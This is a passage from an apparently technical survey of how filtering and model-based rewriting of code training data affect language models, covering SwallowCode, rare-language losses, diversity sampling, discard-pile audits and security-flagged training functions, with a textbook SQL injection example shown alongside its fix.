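| Style rewrite, then self-containment rewrite | 54.0 | 48.1 |
| Stack-Edu, for comparison | 37.0 | 32.0 |

The two filters together added about two points, while the two rewrites added about 15. The scoring filter added less than one point on either test. Stack-Edu had raised the Python score of a much weaker model by five points, but here it did no better than the unfiltered files.

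The scoring filter also took a lot of computing time, about 19,500 GPU-hours to rate the files. The style rewrite took about 23,700, only 22% more. The gap would usually be larger, because most developers have a large model rate a sample and then train a small one to score the rest. The style rewrite alone used as much computing time as 15 of the training runs that tested it.

Although SwallowCode is meant to save flawed files, its syntax check and linter removed 41% of the files before rewriting began. When the team applied the style rewrite to the unfiltered files, the scores were 46.5 and 40.7, which is 2.1 and 0.4 points lower than with the filters. A developer who cares about coverage could skip both filters and lose little on these tests, though rewriting the extra files would take more compute. During rewriting, the pipeline also dropped any file too long for the model to process along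 with its answer, and any response from which it could not extract the code.

It is hard to tell how much of the 15-point gain would carry over to other work, because the rewritten data has much the same form as the HumanEval tasks. The style rewrite adds type hints (notes on what kind of value each input is) and docstrings (descriptions at the top of a function), and the self-containment rewrite produces stand-alone functions.

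On MBPP, however, the style rewrite lowered the score by about ten points. Fujii and colleagues traced the drop to function names. MBPP's tests call functions with names such as `is_Power_Of_Two`, but the model had learned to write `is_power_of_two`, so the tests could not find the function. They judged the benchmark unsuitable and left it out. That is reasonable for measuring problem solving, but a programmer using the model on an old project would run into the same fault, because new code there has to use the existing names.

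The rewriting model might also have put memorized benchmark answers into the data. The team searched SwallowCode for text matching the HumanEval prompts and found none, but the search could miss reworded problems. The team's other check used a mathematics benchmark newer than the rewriting model's training data, so its result does not apply to code. The gain also appeared in a second model, Qwen2-7B. After 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining, it scored 49.6% on HumanEval with SwallowCode and 39.3% with Stack-Edu.

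### What a rewrite can lose

Here is an invented function that reads a temperature sensor through the Python library pySerial:

```python
def rd(p):
    # rev B: first reply after wake is stale, ask twice
    p.write(b'\x01')
    time.sleep(0.02)
    p.flushInput()
    p.write(b'\x01')
    d = p.read(2)
    return (d[0] * 256 + d[1]) / 10.0
```

A model with instructions like those for SwallowCode might turn it into this:

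```python
def read_temperature(port: serial.Serial) -> float:
    """Return the sensor temperature in degrees Celsius."""
    port.reset_input_buffer()
    port.write(b'\x01')
    high, low = port.read(2)
    return (high * 256 + low) / 10
```

Most quality scorers would probably rate the second version higher, but it is wrong for one revision of the chip. The original requests a reading, waits, discards the reply and requests another. A reader who didn't know the hardware would take the first request for a mistake, and the SwallowCode prompt tells the model to remove redundant operations. The rewrite clears the buffer before its only request, which is the usual order, so on that revision it returns the stale value. It also drops the comment that explained the odd sequence, and that comment may have been the only public record of the fault.

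The rewrite replaces `flushInput()` with `reset_input_buffer()`, the name pySerial adopted in version 3.0, so the function crashes with older versions of the library. If a rewriter updates every such call, the training data will contain few examples of the old ones, and the model will be less useful to people who maintain old systems. Other files in the project also still call `rd`, which no longer exists after the rewrite.

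A parser accepts both versions. A test with a simulated sensor that always responds correctly would also pass both, once adjusted for the changed name. Only a test that imitates revision B would expose the error. For SwallowCode's rewritten files, Fujii and colleagues report only syntax errors, which they found in 0.73% of a sample of 100,000 after the style rewrite and 0.46% after the self-containment rewrite. Those rates are low, but they don't measure changes in behaviour. Running the old and new versions on the same inputs, as Jain and colleagues did, is a much better check where possible. It is hardest for code that interacts with hardware, networks or other services.

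### Learning to make small edits

A developer can limit the damage by restricting what the model may change. *REFINEX* (Bi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) allowed only deletions from web text, out of concern that a model free to make other changes would "over-edit", imposing its own style and making the text less varied.

A 72-billion-parameter model first rewrote nearly 5 million documents freely. An algorithm then found the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn each original into its rewrite. The team kept the deletions and discarded the other edits, along with documents where the model had inserted or replaced long passages. They used the remaining 2 million or so examples to train a model with only 0.6 billion parameters to issue three commands: remove a range of lines, remove a given string from a line, or keep everything. An ordinary program carries out the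 commands. Because a command such as `remove_lines(1, 18)` takes a few tokens however much text it deletes, the small model can process a large corpus with little compute.

Bi and colleagues trained models of up to 750 million parameters from scratch on 20 billion tokens of the result. The largest did 2.6% to 7.2% better on average than models trained on data from other filtering and editing methods. They used only general text, so it is unclear whether the method works for code. Commands that act on lines would suit copyright notices, embedded data and blocks of disabled code. But removing one wrong line can break a program, and a parser would catch only some of those cases. In the sensor example, a deletion-only model could delete the first request or the comment, but it could not rename the function or update the old call.

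### What developers of larger models report

The evidence that rewriting beats filtering is stronger for mathematics than for code. After a learned filter brought only small gains on code, *daVinci-LLM* tried rewriting its mathematical web text. A 235-billion-parameter model was instructed to remove noise and reorganise the explanations while preserving the meaning. In a comparison over 500 billion training tokens, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 38 to 45, but the score on simpler word problems rose by only 1.4 points. The average code score rose by 0.35 points, a small gain that is unsurprising because the code data had not changed. The paper suggests that refining code might help more than filtering it did, but does not test this.

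The daVinci team's definition of refinement also excludes some of what SwallowCode does. Under that definition, refinement may not add outside knowledge, and steps in which a model supplies new material are a separate category. SwallowCode's self-containment rewrite belongs in that category because it replaces algorithms and expands trivial scripts.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes using a 480-billion-parameter coding model to rewrite web pages about programming, removing advertisements and leftover page code. The developers report substantial gains on several code benchmarks. Rewriting a sentence on such a page seldom breaks anything, so the result gives little guidance on rewriting source files.

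*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 10.6-trillion-token corpus that combines raw source files with rewritten code, translations between programming languages, generated tests and code reviews. The developers found that synthetic data complements raw code, especially for smaller models.

*CodeAlchemy* (2026) extends rewriting to 15 languages. It scored the files of Stack-Edu from 0 to 10 and found that most languages averaged below 5, although Stack-Edu had already been filtered for quality. Because computing power was limited, it rewrote only the files that scored 4 to 6, which it judged to have the most room for improvement. This is a sensible use of limited computing power, but the lowest-scoring files must still be either kept as they are or dropped.

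### One model's habits

In a sample covering all score levels, the *CodeAlchemy* rewrites averaged about 8 regardless of the original file's score. The judge was a larger model from the same family as the rewriter, so the scores may just reflect a bias toward that family's style. Even so, rewriting that brings files of every quality to about the same score probably makes them more alike in other ways too.

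Jain and colleagues saw something similar in their cleaned contest solutions, where five helper functions, including `dfs`, `build_graph` and `gcd`, each appeared in about 3% to 8% of the problems. Fujii and colleagues acknowledge that SwallowCode may reflect the names and solutions that Llama 3.3 tends to produce. They chose to rewrite real files instead of generating new ones partly because a 2024 study by Hao Chen and colleagues had found that synthetic data with little variety limits model performance.

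Training on the originals as well is the obvious protection, but one of the SwallowCode experiments suggests that it reduces the benefit of rewriting. A half-and-half mixture of files from before and after the style rewrite scored 41.2% on HumanEval, against 39.5% for the originals alone and 48.6% for the rewrites alone, so the mixture brought less than a fifth of the gain. Possibly the model improves on HumanEval mainly by adopting the rewriter's style, and a mixture leaves it switching between two styles. If so, the HumanEval scores exaggerate the loss from keeping the originals. Fujii and colleagues did not test the models on editing existing projects, where familiarity with untidy code should help most.

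Results from *daVinci-LLM* also suggest that variety matters. Three quarters of the way through pretraining, the team added questions and answers, most of them written by models. Code scores rose at first but collapsed when this material made up more than 30% of the mix. The team suspects that its 26 billion tokens of code questions were too few and too similar. Later in training, the same model improved when the material made up 70% of the mix, so the limit was not fixed.

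### Machine-written code already in the crawl

Even model developers who never rewrite a file now train on code that models wrote. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces of coding agents, which are language models that edit a project by themselves, in 128,018 GitHub projects. By 21 February 2026, between 22% and 29% of the projects had them. Most of the adoption happened between March and October 2025, and the crawl behind The Stack v3 ended partway through that period, in August. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that agents built a large proportion of new projects almost entirely.

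These counts are probably too low, because many agents leave no obvious mark. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of more than 180 million repositories, combined evidence including bot accounts, commit messages and configuration files. Searching only for bot accounts would have undercounted the use of Anthropic's Claude Code thirtyfold.

In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how AI-generated code differs from human code. They searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credit a tool, such as "by ChatGPT". After filtering, they had 36,855 functions and other fragments and 7,471 whole files that a model had probably written. They compared each with code of similar length in the same language and repository, from before the project's first known use of AI.

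Most of the 77 measures showed little or no difference between the machine-written and human code. The machine-written code had more comments and fewer duplicate lines (14%, compared with 28%). A security scanner raised 10.0 warnings per thousand lines of machine-written code, compared with 13.6 for the human code.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), which seems to contradict this, compared human functions in Python, Java and C with functions that several models wrote, and found the models' functions about half as long, half as complex and more alike in style. The two results are compatible because Mao and colleagues matched their samples by length, which rules out a difference in length and makes a difference in complexity less likely. They also studied code that programmers had chosen, edited and fitted into a project. Their sample depends on people disclosing that they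 used AI, and consists mostly of code credited to general chat models. Code from agents that work alone may be less like human code.

Ordinary quality filters are unlikely to flag machine-written code. It usually parses, has comments and contains few copies, so duplicate removal and a scorer that rewards comments would tend to favour it. Rules that search for phrases such as "generated by" can remove the wrong examples, because they drop a script whose author credits ChatGPT and keep an identical one whose author doesn't.

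Much less is known about whether unlabelled machine-written code harms a model than about how common it is. SwallowCode showed that a model can gain a great deal from machine-written text, but that text came from a strong model rewriting human files under detailed instructions. Unlabelled output in a crawl comes from many models, with varying amounts of human checking. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers in *Bridging Generation and Training* and found that few studies change one property of the training data while holding everything else fixed, and that undisclosed sources make it hard to trace a model's faults to its data.

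A cutoff date would keep out most machine-written code, but it would also exclude code that uses any library or language feature released since. Testing whether that is worthwhile would require two large sets of files that differ only in whether a person or a machine wrote them. The 7,471 files that Mao and colleagues matched are far too few for a pretraining run.

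## Which useful code is lost, and how to find out

A filter's overall figures mostly reflect its performance on a few big languages. According to *Agnostics* (2025), a paper on teaching models to program in rarer languages, 10 of the 619 languages in The Stack v2 make up more than 90% of the dataset, while Fortran makes up 0.07%.

### Small languages and specialised fields

The before-and-after counts in *StarCoder* that showed a 12% loss of Racket files show much larger losses elsewhere.

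| Language | Main use | Before | After | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATLAB | engineering and numerical work | 967 | 93 | 90% |
| Yacc | generating parsers | 25,775 | 7,451 | 71% |
| Standard ML | functional programming, theorem provers | 48,995 | 19,630 | 60% |
| Stata | statistics | 31,282 | 24,208 | 23% |
| Mathematica | symbolic mathematics | 26,895 | 22,653 | 16% |
| Fortran | scientific simulation | 165,446 | 158,792 | 4% |
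| VHDL | chip design | 60,027 | 58,208 | 3% |
| Julia | numerical work | 298,672 | 295,364 | 1% |

Three of the five largest losses are in languages for scientific and statistical work, but Fortran and Julia, also used for scientific work, lost almost no code. Hardware description languages also lost little at this step. They are more at risk from learned scores, since the scorer in *Seed-Coder* had no rated examples of Verilog, a major language for chip design.

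Some of the missing files may not have been code in the listed language, because BigCode assigned languages by file extension alone. The game-making program GameMaker saves project data under `.yy`, which Yacc grammars also use. Classifying by extension also loses good code before any filter runs. The collection had under 2 MB of the language D because of misclassified files. It had only 77 Verilog files, compared with 46,915 in the newer SystemVerilog, probably because other languages share Verilog's usual extension, `.v`.

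Some old languages have little public code to begin with. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) describes COBOL as having few public training examples and being underrepresented in benchmarks. A developer who filters out good COBOL code will therefore have trouble replacing it and may never see the damage in a test score.

Scientists also do much of their programming in notebooks, files that mix code, text and results. Notebook software saves them as JSON, so rules written for source code give wrong results on them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, describes turning each notebook into a plain script, dropping the outputs and applying separate thresholds. More than 30,000 of BigCode's notebooks didn't name their programming language, and a program that guesses languages couldn't identify it for 6,400 of them.

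### Code full of numbers

BigCode exempted Assembly from its letter rule, but useful number-heavy code occurs in every language. Numerical integration routines, for example, often contain tables of constants like this one:

`0.1294849661688697, 0.2797053914892767, 0.3818300505051189,`

Suppose a file contains a routine of 3,000 characters, 1,800 of them letters, and a table of constants with no letters and about 60 characters per line. The file falls below the 25% threshold for letters once the table exceeds 4,200 characters, or about 70 lines. The rule therefore keeps the file with a 60-line table but discards it with an 80-line one, although the routine is equally good in both cases.

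Most of the number-heavy files that filters remove are probably data. In StarCoder's counts, Julia lost 1% of its files but 15% of its bytes, and F# lost 2% of its files but 32% of its bytes. The removed files were few but very large, which suggests they held data rather than programs. However, the byte counts would look much the same if the filter had also removed a few good numerical libraries.

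### Comments in languages other than English

There is little direct evidence on how filtering affects source files with non-English comments, but several published choices favour English. BigCode dropped GitHub issues in other languages because its tool for finding personal names needed English text. *Preprocessing Source Code Comments for Linguistic Models* (2022) treated comments in other languages as non-linguistic material. That was reasonable for modelling English comments, but it would be harmful if someone reused the cleaning step for a general code model. Ben Allal and colleagues warned that their characters-per-token filter might penalise comments in other languages.

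The Stack v3 applies no such language test to comments, yet Hugging Face reports that most of the natural language in it is English. A filter that penalises unfamiliar text would therefore remove some of the already small share of code with comments in other languages. A sound Java program with Korean comments also teaches a model how Korean programmers describe code, which it can't learn from the English equivalent.

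### Code inside web pages

Code in tutorials, documentation and forum answers has to pass filters that developers designed for prose. Typical rules check average word length, the number of symbols and the presence of common words such as "the". Page parsers can damage the code before it reaches these filters. Reflection AI wrote its own parser because existing ones often corrupted or dropped code and mathematics.

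Reflection AI then applied a widely used set of web filtering rules to the technical pages it had chosen for training. The rules would have removed 80–88% of the tokens in each of three subject areas (code, mathematics and other science). That is about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of the distinct tokens in the model's pretraining data. These figures measure disagreement between the rules and the company's own selection. The company ran no training comparison to measure how much the pages helped.

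Its remedy was to sort pages by subject before filtering. Small classifiers picked out mathematics, code and science, in that order, and only the remaining pages were divided into English and non-English. A programming page in Portuguese can therefore go into the code group if the classifier recognises it. Hand-written rules then removed 18% of the tokens in the code group, compared with 68% for general English pages. Filtering of the code group was still strict overall, since learned scores removed 52% of what remained.

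General web pipelines remove much more data. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, standard rules left 13% of the tokens in a web crawl, and duplicate removal plus a quality classifier reduced that to 2.1%.

### Quality against diversity: the leverage-score study

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, measured how selecting web text with a quality classifier affects a model's grasp of code. They started with about 200 billion tokens from one crawl, already cleaned by rules and deduplicated, and selected subsets in different ways.

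The quality method was DCLM-fastText, a widely used classifier that favours text resembling instruction data and popular explanations on Reddit. The alternative, leverage-score sampling, favours documents unlike those already chosen. It represents each document as an embedding z of length 1 and gives it the score

ℓ(z) = zᵀ (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ z,

where X holds the embeddings of the n documents chosen so far, I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant. The same score can be written as a sum over the main directions in which the chosen documents vary:

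ℓ(z) = Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

Here σᵢ² is the share of the chosen data that lies along direction i, and zᵢ² is the share of the new document that does. Suppose 75% of the chosen data lies along one direction, 24% along a second and 1% along a third. Ignoring λ, a document entirely along the first direction scores 1/0.75, or about 1.3, and one entirely along the third scores 1/0.01, or 100. The program processes the crawl in batches of 1,024 documents. In each batch, it chooses a few documents at random, then repeatedly adds those with the highest scores.

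For each selection, Ma and colleagues trained two 1.1-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens each, one with web text alone and the other with 70% web text and 30% code. They used leverage scores to select the code from the Python, Java, JavaScript, Go, PHP and Ruby portions of StarCoder's training data.

The code score is the model's loss in bits per byte of text, averaged over HumanEval and versions of MBPP in the six languages. Lower is better. The general score is average accuracy, in percent, on seven multiple-choice tests of science and everyday reasoning.

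| Web text chosen by | Code score, web only | General score, web only | Code score, with code added | General score, with code added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage score, top 40% | 2.56 | 48.9 | 0.625 | 49.9 |
| Leverage score, top 50% | 2.57 | 48.2 | 0.627 | 49.2 |
| Quality classifier, top 40% | 2.67 | 50.2 | 0.637 | 51.5 |
| Random | 2.73 | 47.7 | 0.645 | 49.3 |

With web text alone, the quality-filtered model was 4% worse at predicting code than the model trained on the diverse 40%. Adding the code corpus greatly improved every model and narrowed the gap to 1.9%. With two other selections of code, the gap was just under 1% each time. These differences are small and the team does not report repeated runs, but the quality-filtered model did worse in all four comparisons.

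The quality classifier scored higher than the alternative on the general tests, by 1.3 points with web text alone and by 1.6 with code added. A developer who judged the filter by those tests would not notice the loss of useful code. The classifier also beat random selection on code in three of the four comparisons, but it kept less of the useful material than the alternative did.

To find out why, Ma and colleagues used a simple detector to count the code-related documents that each method kept when it selected 40% of a pool of about 30 million documents. A random 40% contained 1,003 code-related documents, so the whole pool must have held about 2,500. Dividing each method's count by 2,500 gives an estimate of its coverage.

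| Method | Code documents kept | Approximate coverage | Bits per byte on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage score | 1,879 | 75% | 0.625 |
| DCLM-fastText | 1,544 | 62% | 0.637 |
| NeMo Curator classifier | 1,378 | 55% | 0.638 |
| Random | 1,003 | 40% | 0.645 |
| QuRater | 837 | 33% | 0.640 |
| Dolma 3 classifier | 712 | 28% | 0.656 |

Two of the four quality classifiers kept fewer code documents than random selection would have. A lack of code examples in training can't be the whole explanation, because code made up 18% of the instruction data that DCLM-fastText was trained to favour. Code prediction mostly improved as coverage rose, except with QuRater. But the few hundred code documents detected among 12 million are too few to change a model this much. The detector probably recognised only the most obvious cases, so its count is a proxy for a much larger amount of technical text.

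The best compromise in the study was quality-filtered web text combined with diversity-selected code. It had the highest general score, and its code score was 3.9% better than with randomly selected code. This supports using a quality classifier for prose and a different method for code. All six programming languages in the study were popular, so it provides no evidence about small ones. Selecting by leverage scores, like other methods that favour variety, would also keep unusual garbage, so the data has to be cleaned first.

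### Text files with no detected language

The largest group of files excluded from The Stack v3 is the 14.8 billion with no detected language, nearly half of all the text files that the crawl captured. These files never reached a quality filter. Hugging Face describes them as data files, the text of PDFs, formats from specialised fields and so on. The release leaves out their contents but lists every file.

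Each entry gives the file's path, and the record for its repository gives the exact version that the crawler saw. Together they are enough to find the file on GitHub again. Entries also carry a hash of the contents and sometimes the size and licence, so a developer can do much of the work before downloading anything:

1. Group the entries by file extension and count the distinct hashes in each group. This removes exact copies.
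2. Download a few dozen files per extension and read them.
3. Fetch the rest only for extensions that turn out to contain programs.

A developer of a model for chip design, for instance, could recover the scripts of a design tool whose extension the detector doesn't know. The developer would have to remove near-duplicates after the download, since these entries have no cluster numbers, and couldn't recover files from repositories that have since disappeared.

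The crawler also classified every file with a zero byte as binary and kept no hash for it. Some Windows programs save text in UTF-16, which uses two bytes for each ordinary letter, one of them zero, so some source code must be among the "binary" files.

### Why a rare example can matter

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a mathematical argument against dismissing rare examples one by one, which a developer might do with the lost code on the grounds that few users will ever ask about it. The paper considers a model that learns to assign labels, such as the names of objects in pictures. The data consists of a few common groups and a "long tail" of rare ones, some of which appear exactly once in a training set of n examples.

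If such a group is extremely rare, the model will almost never meet it again, and ignoring the example costs nothing. If its frequency is about 1/n, the model will meet it about once in every n predictions and get it wrong. A single example doesn't reveal which case applies. The expected cost of failing to learn it is the average frequency of groups that appear once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

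where α is the unknown frequency of a group and E is the average over possible frequencies. Feldman works this out for 50,000 groups and 50,000 examples, with the second most common group half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. The result is about 0.47/n. Failing to learn 100 one-off examples would thus cause about 47 extra errors in the next 50,000 predictions. About 17% of the examples are one-offs, and a model that ignored them all would have an error rate about 7 points above the best possible.

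In an invented example, a million files include some from 1,000 real topics, each with a frequency of one in a million, and some from 100,000 kinds of junk, each with a frequency of one in 100 million. On average, about 370 topics and 990 kinds of junk appear exactly once. A filter that discards all these one-offs is right 73% of the time. But the 370 topics account for 97% of the group's future occurrences, so the filter discards nearly everything of value in the group.

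The argument depends on several assumptions, and some of them fit code poorly:

- The model assigns labels, and every example in a group has the same label. A code model instead predicts long sequences of tokens.
- The model can't work out the answer from other groups. A loop in Fortran resembles a loop in C, so this is only partly true of code. It is truer of the commands for a particular chip.
- Nobody knows the frequencies in advance. Developers often know more than this, since a file's language and project say something about whether its kind will recur.
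- Learning one example improves predictions for the rest of its group.
- Most labels are correct.
- Future cases follow the same frequencies as the training data. Much COBOL runs on private systems, so people may need help with it far more often than its share of GitHub suggests.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on images. They estimated how much each training image increased a model's chance of labelling that same image correctly. The increase is large for images that the model has to memorise. In ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it was at least 0.3 for 32% of the training images. Removing these images lowered accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. The difference is modest, but the memorised images included mislabelled ones and outliers. Feldman and Zhang also found 1,298 test images,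 2.6% of the total, that each depended heavily on a single training image.

*SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that this kind of score cannot distinguish useful rare examples from useless ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples also help a model combine features in new ways. These papers don't prove that a code model needs every unusual file, but they do mean that rarity alone is a bad reason to discard one.

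### Sampling the discard pile

Lawyers have a similar problem when software sorts documents for a court case, and their standard check is called an elusion test. A reviewer reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. With 95% confidence, between 0.06% and 0.81% of all the discarded documents are relevant, which is 60 to 810 documents. The software had found about 4,000 relevant documents, so its coverage was between 83% and 99%.

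A filter may have discarded many useful files even if a sample of its discards contains none. If a sample of n discarded files has no useful ones, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3/n. For 300 files, that is 1%, so a discard pile of 100 million files could still hold a million useful ones. To lower the limit to 10,000 files, an auditor would have to read 30,000 discards and find no useful file. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug side effects, points out that the rule also applies within subgroups, so an audit can apply it to each language separately.

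Let K and D be the numbers of kept and discarded files in a group, and p and q the useful shares in a sample of each. Then

coverage = K·p / (K·p + D·q).

Here is an audit with invented numbers, using 300 kept and 300 discarded files from each language:

| Group | Kept | Useful in sample | Discarded | Useful in sample | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 90,000,000 | 270 of 300 | 10,000,000 | 15 of 300 | 99.4% |
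| Verilog | 300,000 | 270 of 300 | 200,000 | 120 of 300 | 77% |
| MATLAB | 100,000 | 240 of 300 | 400,000 | 60 of 300 | 50% |
| All | 90,400,000 | | 10,600,000 | | 99.2% |

A single sample of 300 files from the whole discard pile would contain about 283 in Python but only 11 in MATLAB and 6 in Verilog, too few to reveal either problem. Reflection AI handled a similar difficulty when it checked scanned documents for rare errors. It sampled more pages from the risky types, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the totals still described the whole collection.

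Estimating coverage requires a sample of the kept files as well as the discards. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that reviewing only the discards can lead to an overestimate of coverage. In the MATLAB row, assuming every kept file is useful would raise the estimate from 50% to 56%.

Cormack, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery*, add that such estimates are meaningful only if the judgements are independent. An auditor should therefore mix kept and discarded files and hide the filter's decisions from the reviewers. A language model that supplied the ratings for a quality filter is poorly suited to auditing that filter, because it will repeat its mistakes.

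A discarded file isn't a loss if a near-identical copy survives, so the auditor should first set aside discards whose near-duplicate cluster still has a member in the training set. The auditor should group the remaining discards by where the filter is likely to make errors, starting with programming language, then field, comment language and the rule that removed the file. For synthetic problems, difficulty matters most, because faulty tests reject correct solutions to hard problems more often.

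Reading 600 files for each of 30 groups makes 18,000 files, about as many as BigCode's volunteers read when they checked extensions.

### Comparing loss by group

An audit shows how much useful code a filter removed, but the developer has to train models to find out whether losing that code hurts performance. Before filtering, the developer holds out some repositories as a test set, keeping only files that reviewers judged useful and that have no near-copies in the training data. The developer then trains one model on the filtered data and another on a random selection of the same size, with the same token budget for both. The five-star experiment lacked this random-selection control.

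The developer then compares the two models' bits per byte in each group:

bits per byte = total loss / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

The total loss is the sum of −ln p over all tokens. Dividing it by the number of bytes makes groups easier to compare, because unusual text splits into more tokens. If a 4,000-byte program has 1,000 tokens and an average loss of 1.0 per token, its loss is 0.36 bits per byte. A 4,000-byte file with many constants might have 2,000 tokens at the same average loss, or 0.72 bits per byte. The two files have the same loss per token, but the second has twice the loss per byte.

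A filter can raise a model's average score by making it better at Python while also making it worse at Verilog. Short experiments may miss such losses. A run of 10 billion tokens that follows the proportions of The Stack v2 contains only about 7 million tokens of Fortran, so the filtered and unfiltered models both learn little of it and may score about the same. Each group also needs files from many repositories, since files from one project resemble each other.

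### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to set thresholds by language. Reflection AI set each programming language's limits on file size, line length and the share of letters after examining how those measures were distributed in that language. An audit can improve on this by finding, for each language, the strictest threshold that still keeps, say, 95% of the useful files. Thresholds set by language don't protect groups of files within a language, such as scientific Python or Java with Japanese comments.

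Reflection AI's web-code filter also used rules that removed a page only if its quality score was low. Suppose a rule and a scorer each wrongly flag 10% of the good files and correctly flag 90% of the bad ones, independently of each other. Requiring both flags would remove only 1% of the good files and still catch 81% of the bad ones. In practice, the rule and the scorer make more of the same mistakes than this assumes, so the benefit would be smaller.

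A developer can also reserve a share of the data for small groups, for example by exempting rare languages from every filter except duplicate removal and licence checks. StarCoder's filters removed about 1.2 GB in total from MATLAB, Yacc, Standard ML, Stata and Mathematica. Restoring all of it, including the junk, would have enlarged the 816 GB training set by only 0.15%.

BigCode considered changing the mix of languages but kept the natural proportions, partly because popular languages have more users. The evidence for repeating files in rare languages is weak. *Agnostics* cites earlier work in which repeating them more often in pretraining brought only small improvements, and fine-tuning on them brought almost none. Reserving a share of the data for rare languages or sampling them more heavily can prevent some losses, but it can't make up for code that was never public.

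Small groups may also benefit from strict filtering if the filter scores them accurately. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), models trained repeatedly on small, high-quality selections of German web text consistently beat models trained once on a larger, less filtered mixture. But German has far more text than most programming languages have code, and the filter relied on strong models that could assess German. The result may not apply to a language like Verilog if the scorer has no examples of it.

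Publishing what was excluded lets other people find mistakes that the developers missed. Outsiders can see that MATLAB lost 90% of its files only because BigCode published a table of counts. The Stack v3 goes further by releasing the full collection, which has 770 languages, alongside the training set, which has 713. Some of the 57 missing languages were on a blocklist of formats that aren't code. Anyone who disagrees with a removal can restore the files from the full collection.

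Hugging Face removes personal data from the training set but not from the full collection, so publishing it in full may also expose passwords and email addresses. A list of the removed files' paths and hashes, with the reason for each removal, would expose much less and still let an outsider draw a sample and audit the filter.

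## Effects on security and maintainability

A program can pass every unit test and still be dangerous to run. This line of Python looks up a user in a database:

`db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")`

It works for ordinary names. But a visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name changes the meaning of the query and gets every user's record. This attack is called SQL injection, and the usual defence is to pass the name separately:

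`db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = ?", (name,))`

Both versions pass tests that use ordinary names, so neither a test-based filter nor HumanEval can distinguish them. Passing tests is also weak evidence of maintainability, or how easily a programmer can change the code later.

Developers look for such faults with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The widely used analyser Semgrep searches for patterns such as a query built by joining strings. The linter that filtered files for SwallowCode is also a static analyser.

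### Fine-tuning with and without flagged functions

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing flagged code from the training data makes a model write less of it. They extracted Python functions with English descriptions from The Stack, standardized their formatting, and dropped tests and very long functions. Of the remaining 5.5 million functions, they used 4.41 million for training and held out 551,641 for the final test.

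They then ran Semgrep on the training functions with 686 rules, 582 of them about security. It flagged 219,723 functions (4.98%) and found syntax errors in another 37,253 (0.84%). Just over half of the issues were violations of "best practice" rules, most often opening a file without naming its text encoding. About a fifth of the flagged functions, or 1% of all training functions, had a security issue. The most common was rebuilding program objects from data that an attacker could have written.

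The team fine-tuned one copy of a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder model on all the functions and another on the 4.16 million without a flag or syntax error. They then had each copy write a function for every held-out description and checked the results with Semgrep.

| Model | Functions flagged | Functions with syntax errors | HumanEval pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 7.09% | 15.45% | 39% |
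| Fine-tuned on all functions | 5.85% | 7.13% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned on clean functions | 2.16% | 6.68% | 50% |

Cleaning removed 6% of the data and cut the share of flagged functions by 63%. HumanEval results differed by one or two tasks, so the removal did not detectably reduce correctness.

The improvement was uneven, however. Multiplying the published totals by each category's share gives these approximate counts of issues in the generated functions:

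| Type of issue | Trained on all functions | Trained on clean functions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | −71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | −75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | −45% |
| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | −32% |

Security issues fell by less than half, and most of the overall drop came from maintainability. One of the two main maintainability faults was a method name without parentheses, as in `return self.is_ready`. This is a bug if `is_ready` is a method, because the line returns the method itself instead of its result, but it is also the normal way to read a stored true-or-false value. The class that defines `is_ready` is outside the function, so the function alone doesn't show which case applies. Some of the 71% drop may therefore be a change of style rather than a reduction in faults.

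The same tool chose the training data and graded the output. The experiment shows that a model can learn to avoid 686 patterns, which is useful, but some flaws, such as a missing check on whether a user may delete a record, match no simple pattern. The team trained each model only once, so its significance tests cover variation between the generated functions but not between training runs.

### Five ways to improve fine-tuning data

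Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, compared this kind of cleaning with four other methods:

- Cleaning: discard solutions that Semgrep flags for errors or severe warnings, or that fail to run.
- Selection: keep the 20% of solutions with the most consistent style, as ranked by a trained model.
- Refactoring: run four automatic tools that tidy layout, unused code and descriptions without changing what the program does.
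- Augmentation: add altered copies of each solution that still pass the tests.
- Synthesis: have Gemini 2.0 Flash write a new solution from the problem description, and keep the original if none of five attempts passes the tests.

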